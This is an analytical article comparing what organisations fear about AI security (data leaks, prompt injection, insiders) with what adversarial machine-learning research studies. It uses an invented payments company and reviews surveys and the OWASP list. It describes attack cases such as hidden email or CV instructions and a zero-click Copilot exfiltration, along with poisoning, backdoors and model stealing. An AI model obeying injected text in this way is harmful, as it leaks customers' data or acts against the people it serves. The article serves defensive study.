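# What practitioners fear and what attack researchers study in the security of AI systems

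## What is being compared?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. Its early work, in the 2000s, dealt with spam filters. The field grew quickly after 2013, when researchers showed that very small changes to a picture could make an image classifier name the wrong object. Since then it has focused largely on attacks that exploit a model's mathematics and on defences that come with proofs. When asked what they fear, practitioners (the people who build, run or secure AI systems inside organisations) mostly name leaks of confidential data, misuse of model outputs, hostile instructions hidden in text, and their own staff and contractors. These concerns overlap only partly with what researchers study, and people disagree about which group has the wrong priorities.

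The difference is easier to see in an invented company that handles card payments for online shops and runs two AI systems. One is a support assistant, a language model rented from a vendor, which reads customers' mail, searches company files, drafts replies and can issue small refunds. The other is a fraud classifier that the company trained in-house to score every card transaction. The company blocks transactions that score above a threshold. When a customer writes to ask why a payment failed, the assistant looks up what the classifier decided.

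The company's security lead worries mostly about the assistant, which might put one customer's bank details into a reply to another. A stranger's message might also get it to search the wrong folder. These worries are reasonable. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let a single crafted email extract company data without the user clicking anything. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports similar weaknesses that exposed customer records. The security lead also thinks about the contractor who can export the whole customer table, a risk that doesn't involve AI.

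A typical attack paper would start with the fraud classifier. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a simple statistical model on a public set of 284,807 card transactions from two days in 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. Using the model's parameters, they calculated which way to shift each input value of the frauds it had caught, then made those changes. The share of frauds the model caught fell from 92% to 56%. They also report that the altered transactions fooled a second model of a quite different type. But 28 of the 30 input values are abstract blends of the original variables, computed to keep cardholders anonymous, and the attack moved each of them by about 2.2 units. A thief with a stolen card affects these blends only indirectly, by picking a shop and an amount. The result doesn't show whether any real purchase would produce the shifted values, which is the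 kind of thing the company's security lead would ask about first.

### The attacks, on one system

Evasion means changing an input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. At the payments company, a thief can carry out an evasion attack without any mathematics by splitting one purchase of €900 into fifteen of €60, so that no single transaction scores above the threshold. Fok and colleagues used a gradient-based attack, which finds the most damaging change by taking the derivative of the model's error with respect to the input. The matching defence is certified robustness, a proof that no input change below a stated size can alter the model's output.

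Poisoning is tampering with training data to damage the model trained on it. Suppose the company retrains its classifier every month and treats each purchase that a cardholder disputes as a fraud. A gang with genuine cards could buy ordinary things and dispute every purchase, which would train the model to classify ordinary shopping as fraud. The company would then block honest customers or stop using the model. A backdoor is poisoning that takes effect only on a trigger the attacker has chosen. The gang might make hundreds of honest purchases with one odd combination of amount and product type, wait for the retraining, and then use that combination with stolen cards. The classifier would work as well as before on every other transaction, which makes a backdoor hard to notice.

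In model stealing, an attacker copies a model's behaviour by querying it and training another model on its answers. If the company shows each shop the fraud score for each of its sales, a dishonest shop can collect the scores and train an imitation. The copy has some value to a competitor, but more to a fraudster, who can use it to work out evasions privately before using them against the original. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that stealing a model is often a step towards other attacks.

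Membership inference is working out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on records they trained on than on new ones, so an attacker who knows the right answer for a record can check whether the model's error is suspiciously low. Knowing that a record was in the training data can reveal something sensitive about a person. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a medical study of a rare disease, where being in the data reveals a person's diagnosis. If the payments company had trained a model only on customers in arrears, being in its training data would reveal a customer's debt.

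Prompt injection is text that a language model receives as data but follows as an instruction. A customer's email to the support assistant might contain, below the complaint, a line telling it to attach another customer's invoices to the reply. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example from recruitment in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*: a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening model to approve it for interview. Older kinds of injection exploit software that confuses data with commands, and programmers can fix them by keeping the two apart. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it, so he thinks that nobody may ever fix the problem completely. He advises giving an assistant that handles outside mail no more privileges than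 the sender would get. The payments company's assistant breaks that rule because it has a refund button.

### The broader fears

Data leakage is confidential information reaching someone not entitled to it, by any route. The route makes no difference to a customer whose details get out. The email with the hidden line would cause a leak, and so would a folder with the wrong permissions that the assistant searches while working as intended, or an employee who pastes a customer's file into an outside chatbot.

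Misuse of outputs covers harm done by people or programs that act on, or exploit, what a model produces. It can happen without an attacker, as when a support agent pays a refund under a policy that the assistant made up. It can also be deliberate. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes the work of a security researcher who earned over $50,000 in rewards for finding faults in customer-service chatbots. One fault was in the common feature that emails a customer a transcript of the chat. The researcher could use it to make a company send phishing emails to other people from its own trusted address. The model wrote the message, but the damage came from what the surrounding software did with it.

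Insider access is the access that staff, contractors and partners have to data, models or systems and could abuse. At the payments company, an analyst knows the fraud threshold and could tell a gang. Insiders can also skip some of the attacks above. An engineer can copy the classifier's file instead of collecting the many thousands of scores a shop would need to imitate it.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

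Each of these dangers assumes an attacker, and a threat model describes what that attacker wants, knows and can do. Whether the attack in a paper is realistic depends on its threat model. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) presents one for card fraud that closely fits the payments company.

The goal is to get as many fraudulent purchases approved as possible before the bank blocks the cards. The fraudster does not need the purchases to look normal to a person, because investigators see only the few transactions that the system has already flagged. (Attacks on image classifiers usually do carry that burden.) For knowledge and capability, Lunghi and colleagues write a transaction as a triple,

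x = (x_c, x_k, x_u),

where x_c stands for what the fraudster controls, such as the amount, x_k for what the fraudster knows but cannot change, such as the card number, and x_u for what the fraudster does not know. That last part is large. Fraud systems compute many of their inputs from the past behaviour of the card and of the payment terminal, and someone who bought a card number yesterday has seen neither history. Nor is there any practice round. An attacker on an image classifier can send a thousand trial pictures before the one that counts, whereas each trial by a fraudster is a real purchase with a card that may be dead afterwards.

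Lunghi and colleagues then built an attack that learns within these limits, and report that it worked on three datasets against two fraud detection systems. So an attacker can still do harm under a tighter threat model.

Attacks are also classified by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters, as Fok and colleagues did with their first model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. For example, the attacker may know the type of model but not its parameters. A transfer attack is computed on one model and used against another that the attacker cannot inspect. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the main reason to assume white-box access is to test a system against the worst case, since a defence that survives an attacker who knows everything should survive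 one who knows less. Researchers don't make this assumption because they think attackers usually have such access. Another reason is security engineers' old rule against relying on secrecy, since secrets get out. Lunghi and colleagues accept this rule but still assume that their fraudster doesn't know the classifier's parameters, arguing that these change over time and that stealing them again after each change would not scale.

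Even the term "black-box" can overstate how much an attacker can observe. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes "invisible" systems, whose ordinary users may not know whether the model did anything, when, or why. The fraud classifier is nearly invisible in this sense, because a thief whose card is declined can't tell whether the cause was the model, a hand-written rule, or the card's spending limit.

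*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) sets out what the standard attacks require. The table below simplifies its scheme and adds prompt injection from the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues.

| Attack | What the attacker must know or see | What the attacker must be able to change | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | The model's parameters | An input to the trained model | A wrong output |
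| Black-box evasion | Often the model's outputs | An input to the trained model | A wrong output |
| Poisoning | The training data, at least roughly | Training records or their labels | A worse model |
| Backdoor | The training data, at least roughly | Training records, and later an input with the trigger | A wrong output on the trigger |
| Model stealing | The model's outputs | The queries sent to it | A copy of the model |
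| Membership inference | The model's outputs and the record in question | The queries sent to it | Knowing whether the record was in the training data |
| Prompt injection | That the model will read a certain text | That text | A leak, a wrong action or a stoppage |

Grosse and colleagues also consider who has access, distinguishing a company's employees and clients, who are within its reach, from third parties. One system can therefore have several threat models. The payments company's engineers have close to white-box access to its classifier, while a stranger with a stolen card can see almost nothing of it.

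### Worry, publication, frequency and loss

Nobody designed the practitioners' list and the researchers' list to be comparable. A survey of practitioners records what they worry about, which depends partly on what they have heard of. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of people who work with machine learning, looked for this link between knowledge and the perception of threat.

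Paper counts reflect what researchers consider new and what reviewers consider publishable. Vassilev and colleagues report more than 11,354 papers on one preprint server alone between 2021 and July 2024. But nobody could publish a paper on splitting a €900 purchase into fifteen smaller ones, however much money the trick costs banks, because every fraud investigator already knows it. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that attack papers are often publishable because they reveal weaknesses in somebody's system, while companies have little reason to describe their defences in comparable detail. Readers of the literature can therefore overestimate how exposed deployed systems are.

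To make decisions, a company needs to know how often each kind of attack happens and how much each one loses it, and neither list includes this. A rare attack can cost more than a frequent one. Suppose that 400 fraudulent purchases of €50 get past the classifier each month, which costs €20,000, and that the assistant leaks customer files once in five years, at a cost of €3 million. Spread over sixty months, the leak costs €50,000 a month, two and a half times as much as the fraud. Yet a security lead who has been in the job for three years has probably never seen one. According to Grosse and colleagues, a company will pay for a defence only if C < p × L, where C is the cost of the defence, p is the chance that the attack happens and L is the loss if it does. An attacker makes a similar calculation and picks the cheapest method that works.

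The probability of an attack is hard to estimate because a successful evasion looks, in the company's records, like any other fraud the classifier missed. One practitioner interviewed for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) described common criminals who run semi-automated fraud through "gaps in the AI or the processes" and have probably never heard of adversarial machine learning. People may disagree about whether this fraud counts as an attack on AI.

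### Why the lists might differ

Practitioners may have blind spots, meaning real threats that they rank low because they don't know about or understand them, not because they weighed them and found them small. The best evidence for blind spots would be successful attacks, of a kind criminals can afford, against companies that had ranked those attacks near the bottom. Weaker evidence would be a finding that people worry more once they know more. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar. In its survey, concern about attacks on machine learning was associated with a background in security, but not with a background in machine learning. However, the survey had twelve respondents, some of them recruited at a cybersecurity conference. The two questions about security background gave p-values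 of 0.017 and 0.035 in a table of six tests, and a standard correction for six tests would require a value below about 0.008. People with security training may also worry more about everything.

Alternatively, researchers may be assuming attackers who do not exist. Evidence for this would be a mismatch between the access attackers have in papers and the access they have to deployed systems, together with records of real attackers who reached their goals by easier means. *SoK* (2026), a review of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, reports that researchers often assume someone can inspect the data and models, while operators frequently depend on AI that a vendor controls. The payments company likewise rents an assistant that a vendor controls.

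Several practitioners interviewed for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* had never encountered an adversarial machine learning attack and concluded that such attacks did not concern them. They may have been right, and the paper raises the possibility that these threats do not occur outside academic research. But they may also have failed to recognise attacks, since many did not know which of their own techniques would make an attack harder. Interviews cannot settle which explanation is right without independent evidence of what attackers were doing.

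Both explanations can hold at once, even for a single attack. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners about the access their systems allow and concluded that research is often "too generous" to the attacker, but that all six attacks they studied remain applicable in practice. A paper might assume a million free queries to the fraud classifier, which no thief will get, while a cruder version of the same attack works with thirty stolen cards and some patience. A security lead who ruled out evasion because the million queries were unrealistic would overlook the cruder attack.

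## What do people who build machine-learning systems say they fear?

Most of what is known about the fears of teams that train their own models comes from two studies, one from 2020 and one from 2022. Both predate the spread of chatbots through companies, and neither included prompt injection in its list of attacks. Recent papers still repeat their ranking of threats, which depends heavily on what the researchers asked.

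### Twenty-eight organisations, one choice each

*Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with people at 28 organisations. The interviewers worked at Microsoft and looked for organisations that had already invested a good deal in machine learning. Eighteen had more than a thousand employees. The largest groups were cybersecurity firms (ten), healthcare organisations (five) and government bodies (four). None were start-ups, and most had their headquarters in the United States or Europe. At each organisation, the interviewers spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, though sometimes one person did both jobs. Sixteen organisations built their models with standard toolkits such as PyTorch, ten relied on a provider's machine-learning service, and two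 built everything from scratch.

The interviewers went through a list of eleven attacks and asked which one would affect the organisation most. Each organisation could pick only one. Ten picked poisoning, six picked model stealing, four picked model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers), four picked backdoors, three picked membership inference and two picked adversarial examples. Nobody picked any of the other five:

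- reprogramming a model to do a job its owner did not intend
- adversarial examples made from physical objects
- a dishonest provider recovering a customer's training data
- an attack on the machine-learning supply chain
- an exploit of ordinary software dependencies

These counts add up to 29 picks from 28 organisations. The paper's table of sectors also adds up to 29, so the team may have counted one organisation twice. Changing any count by one would still leave poisoning first and model stealing second.

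The one-pick rule is a bigger problem, because a company that feared poisoning most and adversarial examples almost as much would add nothing to the count for adversarial examples. The two picks for adversarial examples therefore don't show that the other organisations thought them harmless. The order also depends on how finely the list divides attacks. Backdoors were counted separately from other poisoning, and together the two took 14 of the 29 picks. Model inversion and membership inference both expose training data, and together they took seven, one more than model stealing. Siva Kumar and colleagues write that organisations cared most about attacks that could breach privacy, which seems inconsistent with their own counts.

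They suggest that poisoning came first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that started posting abuse on Twitter within a day of its launch, after users had fed it abuse. A financial technology company that used models to recommend products mentioned Tay. The interviewers worked for Microsoft, which may have helped bring Tay to mind.

The interviewees also talked about threats that were not on the list. One security analyst said the top threats were malware and spearphishing (emails forged to fool a particular person) and that adversarial machine learning looked "futuristic". All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools. Only five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, so at least five of the ten that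 picked poisoning did not claim that knowledge.

### The same people, asked twice

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* allows a better comparison, because the same respondents first answered in their own words and then rated attacks that the researchers described to them. The 139 respondents, who were unpaid, filled in an anonymous questionnaire of 32 questions. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and by messaging members of online communities for people who work with machine learning. Machine-learning engineers, machine-learning researchers and data scientists each made up between a fifth and a quarter of the sample. More than four in five respondents reported knowledge of machine learning, about a third reported knowledge of security, and 29% reported knowledge of adversarial machine learning.

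The sample probably leans towards people who take these attacks seriously. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little, had never come across the topic or saw no relevance to their field. The researchers estimate that up to 35 respondents were academics with no industry experience.

The first question about respondents' daily work and their organisations' AI systems was "what are the most pressing security challenges?" It came before any attack had been mentioned. More than nine in ten respondents answered. Two researchers then read the replies and labelled each with one or more codes, so the figures below count codes rather than people, and the shares are out of all 154 codes.

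| What the reply was about | Codes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data: leaks, sensitive records, safe sharing, "data security" | 52 | 34% |
| Conventional security: access control, the software supply chain | 35 | 23% |
| Adversarial machine learning | 21 | 14% |
| Security within organisations: explaining risks, protecting intellectual property | 20 | 13% |
| Privacy, including compliance with the law | 16 | 10% |
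| General machine-learning problems, such as models that nobody can explain | 10 | 6% |

Respondents named poisoning seven times, evasion three times and model stealing once. Those 11 mentions make up about 7% of all codes. The rest of the 21 adversarial machine-learning codes were less specific, and included a wish to understand the threats. Even if each of the 21 came from a different person, only about 16% of those who answered raised adversarial machine learning.

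The researchers write that they explicitly asked about adversarial machine learning and still received answers about other things. But the printed question was about security challenges in AI systems, and "user access control" is a perfectly good answer to it. One respondent explained the choice by saying that traditional attacks generally work on AI systems too and "still seem to be most prevalent".

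The largest category, data, is also the vaguest. Seventeen of its codes were for replies like "data security", which most likely meant keeping data away from people who shouldn't have it. But the researchers point out that nearly every attack on a model goes through data somehow. In the unlikely case that all 17 replies meant poisoning, adversarial machine learning would rise to 38 codes and overtake data, which would fall to 35, level with conventional security.

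The questionnaire then described five attacks in a couple of sentences each, without naming them, and asked how relevant each was to the respondent's work. It also described a threat the researchers made up, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. On average, respondents rated poisoning at 2.37, evasion at 1.99, backdoors at 1.76, and membership inference and model stealing at 1.71 each. The made-up threat averaged 0.26, so most respondents were evidently reading the descriptions.

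Poisoning had gone from seven mentions to first place. But every respondent saw the attacks in the same order, with poisoning first, and apart from the made-up threat, the ratings never rise from one attack to the next. The researchers acknowledge that respondents may have been getting tired. Poisoning was also the only real attack rated statistically higher than the others, and its lead over evasion was borderline (p = 0.05). The differences among the other four could easily be due to chance. The paper says elsewhere that it confirms the 2020 finding on poisoning, but this is weak confirmation at best, since fatigue alone could have put poisoning first.

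Some replies must also have counted as negative numbers in the averages, because the made-up threat's mean of 0.26 could not otherwise have a standard deviation of 1.85. These were presumably the "I don't know" and "I don't understand" replies, since the researchers say they gave a code to replies without a rating. An attack that many respondents didn't understand would then score lower even if everyone who understood it was worried, so poisoning may lead partly because it is easy to explain.

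The next table puts the answers from the two studies side by side. A dash means that the study gives no figure.

| Attack | Picked as most harmful, Siva Kumar and colleagues | Named unprompted, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* | Mean relevance once described, same survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 | 7 | 2.37 |
| Model stealing | 6 | 1 | 1.71 |
| Backdoor | 4 | – | 1.76 |
| Model inversion | 4 | – | – |
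| Membership inference | 3 | – | 1.71 |
| Evasion | 2 | 3 | 1.99 |

Poisoning ranks first in every column, but the middle column excludes the 133 codes unrelated to adversarial machine learning. Evasion, the attack researchers study most, ranks last in the first column and second in the other two, so a claim that practitioners neglect it depends largely on the single-choice question.

### What the question does to the answer

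Open-ended survey questions undercount unfamiliar threats because people can't name a threat they have never heard of. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) describes a 2021 survey by Boenisch and colleagues in which 24% of practitioners had not heard of any of the common attacks on the researchers' list. Someone in that group would leave poisoning out of an open-ended answer but might rate it "very relevant" after reading a two-sentence description. Giving respondents a list of threats can therefore create worries they did not have before.

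The lists also left out some threats. The five real attacks in the 2022 questionnaire all targeted models or their training data, so respondents couldn't rate phishing or a badly configured database above them. The 2020 list included software dependencies and the supply chain, but nobody picked either. Yet in free-text answers in 2022, some respondents brought up the open-source supply chain, and one mentioned Log4j, a logging library in which a serious flaw was disclosed in late 2021. Free-text answers have their own bias towards whatever has been in the news.

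Respondents in the two studies also answered different questions. One was which attack would affect an organisation most. The answer depends on the loss if the attack happens (L in the earlier cost comparison), regardless of its probability (p). The other was about the most pressing challenges in daily work, and the answer to that depends on something closer to p × L. The security lead at the payments company could answer "poisoning" to the first and "who can export the customer table" to the second without contradiction. Respondents in 2022 do seem to have thought the probability was low. Only 17% rated the risk of an attack on their AI systems in the next twelve months high or very high, while half rated it low or very low.

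So the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompting. To isolate it, researchers would have to word the question the same way for everyone and randomly give half the respondents a list and the other half a blank box. The 2022 survey comes closest because it asked the same people both kinds of question, but it changed the wording from "pressing" to "relevant".

The reasons respondents gave for their ratings of membership inference and model stealing were much the same as the worries they had written down before they saw any attack. Among those who called membership inference relevant, the most common reason by far was that it would be a data breach (coded 21 times). For model stealing, the most common reason was loss of intellectual property (8), followed by harm to the business and profit for a competitor (5 each). Some worries about evasion had nothing to do with attackers. The most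 common reason for calling it relevant was its effect on the model's performance, and six replies said that it mattered but was not a security issue. One respondent thought it might be overfitting, a common fault in which a model learns its training examples too closely.

Ratings also varied by type of company. The 15 respondents from IT security companies rated backdoors at 3.0, the same as poisoning, while everyone else rated backdoors at 1.6. They also rated evasion and membership inference higher than the others did. Cybersecurity firms made up about a third of the 2020 sample but only 11% of the 2022 one, so some of the difference between the two rankings may come from the mix of companies. Job roles may matter too. Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025) describes developers as focused on misuse and security analysts as focused on unauthorised access. Lakera sells security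 products for AI, and its respondents were describing a newer kind of system, but a similar split could have affected the 2020 interviews, where a developer and a security specialist made a single choice together.

### Has the order held?

Recent papers can give the impression that practitioners' fears still differ from what attack researchers study. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* states in the present tense that practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft while most research on attacks deals with evasion. But *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* made the same claim in 2021, citing the interviews by Siva Kumar and colleagues. The claim has been repeated for five years, so its appearance in a recent paper isn't evidence of a new measurement. The larger survey by Grosse and colleagues doesn't settle the matter either, since it mainly covered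 the access attackers would have.

No later study seems to have asked both kinds of question of a sample as large as the 2022 one. The later studies are smaller or measure something slightly different, and on the whole their results fit the older pattern.

Kakkad and colleagues come closest to repeating the list question. Their paper appeared in 2026, but they found some of their respondents at a conference in March 2023, so the answers may be older than the publication date suggests. When eight respondents with experience of neural networks chose the best description of an attack on one, five chose poisoning, two chose altered inputs and one chose reverse engineering. They were asked which statement "could be true" of a neural network, so they may have chosen attacks they thought possible but did not fear. Among general categories of security threat, respondents saw information disclosure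 and tampering with data as the most critical for machine-learning models. Poisoning again comes first among attacks on models, and leaks are again prominent when the categories are broader, but the researchers call their sample of 12 too small to generalise from.

Their questionnaire also weakens the evidence for the link they reported between a background in security and concern about attacks. As printed, the question they used to measure concern is whether machine learning is "essential in today's computer ecosystem", and agreement with that is a poor measure of fear.

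Answers are more mixed in open-ended interviews. Without a list of threats to choose from, participants still raise poisoning, but alongside ordinary threats to software. In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), one participant from industry raised malware and data poisoning, and another worried about interference with development pipelines, which they compared to a supply-chain attack. A third had not worked on many systems where people were very concerned about cyberattacks.

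Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *We are not Future-ready*, interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe between June and August 2024. The interviews covered only privacy, so they cannot show how developers would rank it against poisoning or evasion. The developers first spoke freely about risks and then ranked five categories by urgency. They agreed on very little, but paid most attention to how organisations store and manage data, to models that memorise and leak it, and to harmful uses such as deepfakes. Some of the disagreement came from which privacy harms had happened recently, and some from whether a developer had individual users or businesses in mind. The interviewers withheld the categories until after the open question to avoid biasing the answers, but they had already emailed participants the full interview guide, so even the open answers may have been partly prompted.

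Researchers can avoid the problem with questionnaires by reading what developers write to each other, though this only reveals problems developers have noticed. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, 2025) used keywords and a trained text classifier to collect 312,868 security discussions from AI projects. Many of the problems came from complicated dependencies and from components whose inner workings developers couldn't see. Problems with models and data often had no concrete solution. These findings fit the free answers of 2022 much better than the 2020 ranking, in which no one picked software dependencies.

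## What do organisations that use language models and agents fear?

Many organisations rent a model and build software around it rather than train their own, as the payments company did with its support assistant. They therefore have less reason to worry about training data and more reason to worry about what the software can read and do. Data leakage is at or near the top of their fears in surveys and interviews from 2025 and 2026. Security staff now also bring up prompt injection, which neither of the older studies asked about. The main sources are a survey of executives, interviews with security staff and a list compiled by experts. None of them ranks data leakage, misuse of outputs, prompt injection and insider access together, and the evidence is much better for some of these fears than for others.

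### Data leakage

The largest survey appears in *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), which the World Economic Forum wrote with the consulting firm Accenture. The survey ran from 25 August to 1 October 2025, and the Forum kept the answers of 804 qualified people in 92 countries. They included 316 chief information security officers (the executives in charge of security), 105 chief executives and 123 other senior executives. Academics and leaders from civil society and the public sector also took part. Most respondents therefore oversee or pay for AI systems, and probably few build them.

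The World Economic Forum gives three years of results for the question "Which cybersecurity issues related to generative AI concern you the most?", which had six options.

| Option | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaks (exposure of personal data through generative AI) | 21% | 22% | 34% |
| Advancement of adversarial capabilities (such as phishing, malware and deepfakes) | 46% | 47% | 29% |
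| Technical security of the AI systems themselves | 9% | 5% | 13% |
| Increased complexity of security governance | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Software supply chain and code development risks | 8% | 6% | 7% |
| Legal concerns of intellectual property and liability | 8% | 4% | 4% |

The 2026 figures add up to 99%, so each respondent evidently made one choice. Data leaks came first by only five points. Even a random sample of 804 people would show a gap that large by chance about one time in fourteen if the two worries were equally common, and this sample wasn't random. Among the chief executives, 30% chose data leaks and 28% chose attackers' capabilities, a difference of about two people.

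The World Economic Forum calls the change since 2025 a turning point, with attention moving from attackers' use of AI to the exposure of sensitive data. But respondents could choose only one option, so those who stopped choosing attackers' capabilities had to choose something else, and some of them may worry about leaks no more than they did before. Different people may also have answered in different years.

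In the survey, 13% of respondents chose the technical security of AI systems, more than double the share a year earlier. Of the survey's options, this is the closest to the attacks that researchers study, since it would cover poisoning, evasion and prompt injection. The 13% probably excludes some people who fear prompt injection, because those who fear it as a way of stealing data could have chosen data leaks instead.

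Respondents to the survey also said whether each of seven cyber risks had increased, decreased or stayed the same, and 87% said that AI vulnerabilities had increased. The Forum writes that these respondents identified AI vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk, but the question did not ask which risk was growing fastest. Another question asked which cyber risks concerned respondents most for their own organisation. The security chiefs' top three were ransomware, supply chain disruption and flaws in ordinary software, while chief executives ranked AI vulnerabilities second. As in the free answers of 2022, people with security jobs seem to worry more about conventional attacks than about attacks on AI.

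Interviews show more of the reasoning behind the fear of leaks. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch networks for attacks and respond to them. The participants came from 17 organisations and were seven analysts, nine security engineers, three red-teamers (who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses) and six managers or security chiefs. Most were in Western Europe, and all had used language models. The interviews, held between January 2025 and April 2026, lasted 79 minutes on average. Participants sketched how a language model could fit into their work and discussed what might go wrong. The interviewer then showed them five risks and asked how likely and how damaging each would be.

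| Risk shown | What it means | How participants judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | People depend on the model's output and stop checking it | The highest rating in almost all interviews |
| Hallucination | The model produces false or invented information | Critical impact, according to a majority |
| Data leakage | The model exposes sensitive information | High impact, but easy to prevent |
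| Model drift | The model gets worse, or falls behind as threats change | Manageable |
| Bias | Skewed data or outputs lead to unfair priorities | Little interest and sharply divided ratings |

Participants thought a leak would do serious damage because their teams handle patient records, financial transactions and customers' logs. All but one distrusted the companies that provide language models. Managers also worried about their own staff, and one security chief said employees had forwarded data to private email accounts to put it into ChatGPT. Almost everyone thought an organisation could easily reduce the risk by running the model on its own machines, but few seem to have relied on this, since 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud models in their operations centres.

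Running a model in-house keeps data away from the provider, but the model can still show data to the wrong employee. One red-teamer found a badly configured Copilot that revealed the salaries of all employees.

Data leakage is still the best supported of the four fears. It leads in the Forum's large survey, and the evidence doesn't depend on companies that sell a remedy, although Accenture does sell security services. Klymenko and colleagues also found that leaks were prominent in their interviews about privacy.

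### Prompt injection

Thurner and colleagues left prompt injection and poisoning off their list because they wanted participants to assess consequences rather than attack techniques. Many participants raised both anyway and expressed strong concern. One analyst said that attackers could use prompt injection to take over a language model completely and that no reliable defence existed. An engineer rated the risk as high for models open to the public and lower for private ones. A red-teamer warned that a model on an organisation's own servers was still a target.

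People in these jobs have good reason to think of prompt injection, because a security operations centre's model may read suspicious emails and logs of failed logins, and an attacker can write some of that text.

However, these interviews can't show how common the fear is. The participants were security specialists who had volunteered for a study of language models. They had also discussed what could go wrong with such models before they saw the list, so their remarks were less spontaneous than an answer in a blank box at the start of a questionnaire. Thurner and colleagues use words such as "many" and "most" to describe how often a theme came up, and don't treat prevalence as evidence of importance.

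Prompt injection also ranks first in the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of security risks in software built on large language models. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), a non-profit foundation, published the current edition in August 2026. SC Media reports the new order, and the 2025 ranks in the table come from *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026).

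| 2026 | Risk | What it means | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model behave in ways the developer didn't intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application exposes confidential data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | The application depends on a compromised component | 3 |
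| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data or plants a backdoor | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Unlimited use runs up costs, stops the service or lets someone copy the model | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | The model produces convincing but false output | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | The application reveals text meant only for the model | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The index used to look up documents has flaws | 8 |
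| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software acts on the model's output without checking it | 5 |

Hidden context exposure seems to replace "system prompt leakage", which was seventh on the 2025 list. A system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model. OWASP's definition of prompt injection is also wider than the one used so far. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the definition includes input from legitimate users as well as attackers. A customer's instruction could therefore count even if they type it directly into the payments company's assistant rather than hide it in an email or document.

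OWASP says hundreds of AI security experts contributed to the 2026 edition of its list, which also drew on thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, describes it as the first edition to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says the earlier edition recorded what practitioners were seeing, and that in the new one their expertise is checked against incidents.

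But experts who choose to contribute aren't a representative sample of the people who run AI systems, and security companies are closely involved. Wilson is an executive at one of them, Exabeam. Palo Alto Networks contributed to the list, and F5 and WitnessAI are among the project's sponsors. The project counts its more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn, so membership is weak evidence of who shaped the ranking.

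Expert judgement must carry a lot of weight in the final order, because Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Invicti, which sells application-security testing, says the list's editors call this a "defense effect".

Defences could well reduce the count, but this explanation makes prompt injection's first place hard to test, because a high count could be taken as evidence of danger and a low one as evidence that companies are working hard to stop it. Companies also try hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information, yet OWASP found that the incident record for leaks closely matched what practitioners thought. The low count may have a simpler explanation, which is that when an injected instruction makes an assistant leak a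 file, whoever records the incident may classify it as a leak. The count would then be low even if prompt injection had caused many of the leaks.

The list may also create some of the concern it appears to record. Singh and colleagues call OWASP the de facto standard for web application security, and the new edition was downloaded more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours. Some of the security staff interviewed by Thurner and colleagues had probably seen prompt injection at the top of an earlier edition, so their concern and OWASP's ranking are not fully independent evidence.

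Good evidence shows that security specialists take prompt injection seriously, but there is much less evidence about everyone else who runs these systems. The Forum's survey didn't offer prompt injection as an option, and neither the interviews nor the OWASP list gives the share of practitioners who fear it. Vendors' surveys could supply a percentage, but companies such as Lakera sell protection against the attacks they ask about.

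### Misuse of outputs

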